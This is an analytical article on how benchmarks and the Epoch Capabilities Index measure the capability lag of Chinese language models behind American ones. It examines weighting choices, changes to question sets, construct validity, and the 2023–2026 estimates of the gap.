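The two editions also give different gaps for February 2025. In the newer one, DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is only 5 points behind OpenAI's o1, while the older one shows a gap of 23 points with a Google model in the lead. The difference may be because the newer edition uses ratings that correct for the style of the answers. When the leaders are close, this correction can matter more than a year of progress, but it could hardly reverse a lead of more than 300 points. By March 2026 the American lead was 39 points, which predicts a win rate of about 56%.

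### One scale for many tests

The Epoch Capabilities Index deals with saturated tests by combining easy and hard ones. It treats each test as having a difficulty and each model as having a capability, and estimates both from the scores. If model *m* has capability C and test *b* has difficulty D, the expected score is

s = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))).

The number *a* describes how sharply the test separates weak models from strong ones. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty should score 50%.

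The index can compare models that were not tested on the same benchmarks. Suppose models A and B were tested on an easy benchmark, and models B and C on a hard one. B's two scores show how much harder the second benchmark is, which makes it possible to compare A with C. With many models and benchmarks, a computer finds the capability and difficulty values that best fit all the known scores. The units are arbitrary, so the index sets its scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) and 150 to GPT-5 (August 2025).

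The curve also corrects for the ceiling on test scores. On a test with *a* = 0.1, a model 10 index points above the test's difficulty should score 73%, one 20 points above it 88%, and one 30 points above it 95%. The second and third models are as far apart in capability as the first and second, but their scores differ by 7 percentage points instead of 15. A small gap near the top of MMLU can therefore correspond to a sizable gap on the index, if harder tests show the difference.

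The original GPT-4, released in March 2023, scores 125.8 points. The table shows each Chinese-developed model that outscored all earlier ones in Epoch AI's data.

| Date | Model | Index score | Confidence interval | Difference from GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Baichuan-7B | 85.6 | 67.4 to 96.3 | −40.2 |
| Early September 2023 | Baichuan2-13B | 100.2 | 79.5 to 108.5 | −25.6 |
| Late September 2023 | Qwen-14B | 111.8 | 99.6 to 118.0 | −13.9 |
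| November 2023 | Yi-34B | 117.3 | 108.2 to 122.3 | −8.5 |
| May 2024 | DeepSeek-V2 | 125.5 | 118.2 to 128.3 | −0.2 |
| September 2024 | Qwen2.5-72B | 129.3 | 122.1 to 131.4 | +3.5 |

Most of the measured drop in the gap, from 40 points to 8.5 in five months, results from which models the index covers. It has no scores for the 2023 versions of ERNIE Bot, SparkDesk or MiniMax, so a downloadable model with 7 billion parameters represents all Chinese-developed models in June. The November figure is more credible because it uses Yi-34B, which was among the strongest Chinese-developed models on MMLU at the time.

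Yi-34B was also level with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which has 116.6 points. By this measure, Chinese developers matched the model behind the free version of ChatGPT about 11 months after its launch, although the index rates later versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo. In the University of Hong Kong's Chinese-language test, however, ERNIE 4.0 was already close to GPT-4 Turbo, so the index probably understates how well the best closed Chinese models did in Chinese.

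### From points to months

To turn scores into months, Epoch AI takes the best Chinese-developed model on each day and calculates how long ago the leading American model was last at that level. It counts scores within one index point as equal. By this measure, Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months from 2023 to December 2025, and the gap ranged from four to 14 months.

The maximum lag is the 14 months between GPT-4's release on 14 March 2023 and the release of DeepSeek-V2, which matched it, on 7 May 2024. The seven-month average therefore understates the lag behind GPT-4 by half. Epoch AI describes May 2024 as the first time a Chinese model surpassed GPT-4, but DeepSeek-V2 scored 0.2 points lower, so "matched" is more accurate. The first Chinese-developed model in the data to score higher than GPT-4 was Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, released in September 2024. Without the one-point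 tolerance, the lag would have been 18 months.

The uncertainty in GPT-4's score matters even more. Its confidence interval, from 118.6 to 130.4, spans nearly 12 points, which is more than the gap between GPT-4 and Yi-34B. If GPT-4's true score were at the bottom of the interval and the other scores stayed the same, Yi-34B would have come within 1.3 points of it in November 2023, after less than eight months. If it were at the top, no Chinese-developed model in the data would have matched GPT-4 until DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024, after 21 months. The real uncertainty may be somewhat smaller, because the scores of models evaluated on the same tests tend to rise or fall together when the estimates change.

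GPT-4's June 2023 version scores 121.7 points, 4 fewer than the March version. OpenAI may have made the model worse in some respects, but the intervals overlap so much that the difference could easily be noise. Using the June score would reduce GPT-4's lead over Yi-34B to 4.5 points. It would not change the date on which a Chinese-developed model caught up, because none in the data beat Yi-34B's score until DeepSeek-V2.

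That six-month gap in the records is a reason to doubt the measured lag. Alibaba released Qwen1.5-72B in February 2024, but Epoch AI lists it without an index score. If it had matched GPT-4, the lag would have been less than 11 months. ERNIE 4.0 and GLM-4, which also came out before DeepSeek-V2, are not in the data at all. Missing models can only make the measured lag too long, because adding a model can make the date of a match earlier but not later.

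Still, the index narrows the range of guesses made in 2023. Chinese researchers had told Toner, Xiao and Ding that the gap was at least two or three years, which is longer than even the 21 months at the pessimistic end of the index's interval.

The lag did not shrink steadily afterward. By December 2025 no Chinese-developed model had passed OpenAI's o3, released that April, so the lag behind that model was eight months and still growing. The gap between American and Chinese models also varies with the measure used. SPAR compared several measures and found that the largest result was nearly five times the smallest.

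### The lag in late 2026

Most estimates from the second half of 2026 put the lag at roughly three to seven months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the best closed models on 3 December. NDTV reported that the UK's AI Security Institute estimated the leading Chinese open-weight models were four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten for most of 2025. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) calculated a lag of about 4.4 months from the length of the tasks that models can complete. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) used the Epoch index and found an average lag of four months since January. In April, the US government's testing center had put DeepSeek's newest model about eight months behind, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead*. The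 figures from Mozilla and from Edwards and Emberson compare open-weight models with closed ones from any country, but they are still a reasonable guide to the Chinese lag because Epoch AI found that the two gaps were very similar through 2025, when nearly all leading Chinese models were open-weight.

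## What a single benchmark could not show

Between May and July 2023, GPT-4 led the best Chinese-developed model by almost 20 points on C-Eval, 10 on SuperCLUE's closed-ended questions and 37 on its open-ended ones. These numbers cannot all say how much more capable GPT-4 was. The step from "model A scores x points above model B on this test" to "A is that much more capable" needs at least four premises, and each of them failed somewhere in 2023:

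1. The questions represent the tasks that matter. C-Eval asked for no writing or conversation, the main uses of a chatbot.
2. The scoring is valid, so that better answers earn higher scores. On SuperCLUE's open-ended questions, GPT-4 judged its own answers.
3. The models ran under like conditions. On C-Eval's leaderboard, developers chose the prompts for their own models, while the C-Eval team ran GPT-4.
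4. None of the models had seen the questions. Aquila2-34B had apparently trained on test problems from GSM8K.

Saying "that much" also assumes that a point is worth the same everywhere on the scale, which is not true near the top of an exam. The conclusion can still be true when a premise fails, but the size of the gap can change considerably, and sometimes a different model comes out ahead.

### Changing the weights

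ERNIE 4.0 beat GPT-4 Turbo by 0.9 points in total score on the University of Hong Kong's Chinese-language test. The total combines scores for language, school subjects and safety, which 蒋 and colleagues weighted. The table shows the totals when one part is left out and the other two keep their relative weights.

| Parts counted | ERNIE 4.0 | GPT-4 Turbo | Qwen-Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 74.6 | 73.7 | 73.0 |
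| Without school subjects | 75.3 | 76.4 | 71.0 |
| Without safety | 76.9 | 76.1 | 76.1 |
| Without language | 70.9 | 67.6 | 71.4 |

The same answers and grades can put any of three models first, depending on how much each category counts toward the total. ERNIE 4.0 stays ahead of GPT-4 Turbo as long as school subjects count for more than about 18%, and the study gave them 32%. That weight seems reasonable for a student's chatbot but too high for one that answers customers' complaints.

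Each part's score also depends on how its components are weighted. The language score gives nine tasks equal weight. 蒋 and colleagues class two of them, role-playing and acting out a situation, as more advanced. If those two made up half of the language score, ERNIE 4.0's overall lead would shrink to 0.4 points.

The problem extends beyond close races between two models. In *BenchScope*, Sha and Zhao (2026) studied a leaderboard on which the company Hugging Face ranked 4,576 models by their average score on six tests. When they weighted the six tests at random instead of equally, the top model changed in 38% of trials. The model that led with equal weights ranked only 441st in mathematics.

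Equal weights are not neutral either, because two tests may measure nearly the same thing. Sha and Zhao split the differences between the models' scores into independent components. If λ_i is the share of the variation that component i accounts for, the effective number of things the leaderboard measures is

ED = 1 / (λ_1² + λ_2² + … + λ_6²).

ED is 6 if all six components matter equally and 1 if one component accounts for everything. On the leaderboard, the largest component's share was 75.6% and ED was 1.7. Two of the tests, one of reasoning and one of knowledge, ranked the models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.96, so whatever they had in common counted twice.

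### Changing the questions

The gap on SuperCLUE's closed-ended questions was 23 points in May 2023 and 10 in July. Both the questions and the models had changed, so the drop alone does not show that Chinese developers closed more than half the gap in two months.

The July test left out the Chinese-specific and professional questions and used new questions for the ten basic abilities. The best Chinese-developed model was SparkDesk in May and MiniMax in July, although MiniMax had also been tested in May. SparkDesk, by then in version 1.5, was still 15 points behind GPT-4 in July. The gap between GPT-4 and the best Chinese-developed model therefore fell by 13 points from May to July, while SparkDesk's gap fell by 8.

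GPT-4's results suggest that the choice of questions mattered a good deal. In May, CLUE found it at least 20 points ahead of every other model in logic and in "generation and creation". In July, in the scores Xu and colleagues published, it got fewer logic questions right than Claude-instant and tied with MiniMax in generation. Chance explains some of this, because the July test had only 30 questions per category. But it is more likely that the two tests measured different things under the same names than that several rivals caught up with GPT-4 in both abilities within two months.

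The 13-point fall in the gap, from 23 points in May to 10 in July, combines changes in the models with changes in the questions, and the published results don't separate the two. If the July questions would have shown a gap of 12 points in May, the models closed 2 points and the new questions account for the other 11. If the July questions would have shown 23 points in May, the models closed all 13. CLUE could have measured each effect by running the May models on the July questions, or the July models on the May questions.

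### A score at the level of guessing

GPT-3.5 scored 25.7% on the Hong Kong test's secondary-school questions but 40.6% on the college questions, even though eleven of the other thirteen models scored lower on the college questions. 蒋 and colleagues do not explain this unexpected result.

Ignorance of Chinese history and geography is an obvious suspect, but it does not fit well. The published percentages correspond to 23 right answers out of 132 in history and 15 out of 86 in geography, or 38 out of 218 together. Blind guessing would give about 54 and would produce 38 or fewer less than 1% of the time. There are several other possibilities:

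- The model may have replied in a form that the marking could not use. If GPT-3.5 knew half the answers and two thirds of its replies were unusable, it would score about 17%, as it did in these two subjects.
- Some questions had more than one right option. A model that always names a single letter gets all of these wrong. But Qwen-Max scored 96% in history, so GPT-3.5 would have had to handle such questions unusually badly.
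- The order or layout of the options may have thrown it off. *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* (2025) lists eleven studies of this kind of sensitivity. However, a model that simply preferred one letter would still score about 25% if the right answers were spread evenly.
- Someone may have matched replies with the wrong questions. This cannot have happened throughout, because GPT-3.5 got 40% in biology, clearly above chance.

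Unusable replies seem the likeliest cause, but only the raw replies could confirm it.

The choice of explanation affects the ranking. If GPT-3.5 had scored 51% on school subjects, as it did zero-shot on C-Eval, its total would have been 63.1 instead of 57.4. It would have finished seventh instead of tenth, ahead of MiniMax, ChatGLM3 and 360's model.

### Research on what benchmarks measure

Psychologists use the term construct validity for how well a test score supports a claim about what the test is meant to measure. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and 53.4% offered evidence of their validity. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. About a fifth required a special output format, which can itself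 be difficult for a model, and the reviewers recommend testing that skill separately and allowing retries. These percentages are approximate because two reviewers of the same paper agreed only moderately, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested the validity of benchmarks by running 53 models on 56 of them and comparing the rankings. If reasoning tests measure reasoning, their rankings should resemble one another more than they resemble those from knowledge tests. Capability tests often did not show this pattern, and in some cases rankings were more similar between tests with the same answer format than between tests of the same ability. One well-known test of social bias produced rankings closer to those from reasoning tests than to those from other bias tests.

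Either tests named for a single ability fail to isolate it, or a model's abilities mostly rise and fall together. Either way, a profile such as "strong in knowledge, weak in reasoning" needs more support than one test per ability. Desai and colleagues excluded questions in non-Latin scripts, so their result applies to the Chinese-language tests of 2023 only by analogy.

Testers also choose how to set up the harness, the software that puts the questions to a model and marks its replies. *There Is No Neutral Harness* (2026) finds that the top-ranked model depends on a setting that testers rarely report. The questions that separate closely ranked models tend to be the ones whose results change with the settings.

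*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) criticizes the common practice of reporting benchmark results as if they were general capabilities, and tries to estimate the capabilities behind the scores. Its estimates predicted results on unfamiliar benchmarks better than estimates based on scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its size and training.

### The American lead in 2026, measured several ways

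*Close, But How Close?* (Donahue, 2026) compares three measures of the gap between the best American and Chinese models as of February 2026. The gap is 6.8% on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, 3 to 5% on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and 1.4% on Donahue's own index, which uses only independent test results. Donahue is a Kairos Foundation fellow in SPAR, a training program for AI safety research.

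The nearly fivefold range overstates how much the measures disagree, because percentages on such scales depend on where zero is. In Epoch AI's data from December 2025, GPT-5.2 has 152.0 points and DeepSeek-V3.2 has 144.6, a gap of 4.9%. If Epoch AI had set its two reference models at 30 and 50 points instead of 130 and 150, the same gap would be 14.3%.

Donahue says the independent index shows the smallest gap because it excludes developers' inflated scores. But the project found no significant difference in inflation between the two countries, and removing equal inflation should barely change the gap. Inflation could still differ, since the finding rests on only 15 benchmarks. SPAR's site also gives the p-value as 0.29 on one page and 0.13 on another.

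A US government test shows more directly how the choice of questions affects the measured gap. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with American models. The model performed about as well as American models released two months earlier on the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen to report, but on CAISI's benchmarks it performed similarly to GPT-5, released about eight months earlier. The table gives the lead of two American models over DeepSeek V4 Pro, in percentage points.

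| Benchmark | Kind of task | GPT-5.5's lead | Claude Opus 4.6's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cybersecurity | 39 | 14 |
| PortBench | Software engineering | 34 | 16 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract reasoning | 33 | 17 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software engineering | 7 | 5 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Natural sciences | 6 | 1 |
| FrontierScience | Natural sciences | 5 | −2 |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Mathematics | 3 | −5 |
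| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 3 | −2 |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 0 | −1 |

GPT-5.5's average lead is 14 points if each of the nine benchmarks counts equally, and 20 points if each of the five kinds of task does. CAISI weighted the kinds of task equally in its overall estimate, though it fitted a statistical model instead of averaging percentages. The single cybersecurity test therefore counted as much as the three mathematics tests combined, on which nearly every model scored above 90%.

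DeepSeek and CAISI both had an interest in the result. DeepSeek chose its benchmarks for a report on its own product. CAISI says it committed to its benchmarks before seeing results, but outsiders cannot check the private ones. The Decoder, which suspects CAISI of a political agenda, points out that CAISI shows a widening gap while Artificial Analysis shows a fairly steady one.

A model's lag can also look smaller in time than in points. Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag is only 93 days, but it trails the best closed models by 11 to 12 points on Artificial Analysis's index, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026).

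### Size and direction

A version of GPT-4 came first in the C-Eval team's own runs, in both rounds of SuperCLUE, and on GAOKAO-Bench, CLEVA, AlignBench and Xinhua Institute's test, though the size of its lead varied. These results are not independent, since several of the tests use exam questions and two use GPT-4 as judge, but their likely errors differ. Leaked questions from Chinese exams would mostly have helped Chinese-developed models, and GPT-4 led on those exams anyway. A judge biased toward GPT-4 could not have affected tests scored with an answer key or by human graders. Errors could therefore explain GPT-4's lead across all these tests only if different errors had each favored it.

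The overlap between benchmarks supports this reply. The results of Desai and colleagues and of Sha and Zhao suggest that most tests largely reflect one general ability. If so, a model far ahead in that ability should lead on nearly every test.

The argument is much weaker for models that are close together. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, had 15 models summarize legal texts with three different prompts. The rankings had an average correlation (Kendall's τ) of 0.683, so about 84% of model pairs kept their order when the prompt changed. Most changes were among models in the middle with similar scores, while the top and bottom groups stayed separate.

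Sha and Zhao found a sharper case. Across all 4,576 models, those that did better in mathematics also tended to do better on a test of reasoning about stories, with a correlation of 0.50. Within a selected group of 188 models, the correlation was −0.64. The researchers attribute the reversal to size, since larger models do better on both tests. When two tests have a correlation of ρ, the highest correlation that a weighted average can have with both at once is

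r = √((1 + ρ) / 2),

or 0.42 for ρ = −0.64. No total score could represent both abilities well within that group.

In CAISI's results, DeepSeek V4 Pro did not beat GPT-5.5 on any of the nine benchmarks, but it beat Claude Opus 4.6 on four of them, so a single benchmark could have put either DeepSeek or Claude ahead. American and Chinese models have also "traded places" at the top several times since early 2025, according to Stanford's 2026 report, as quoted by Futurism.
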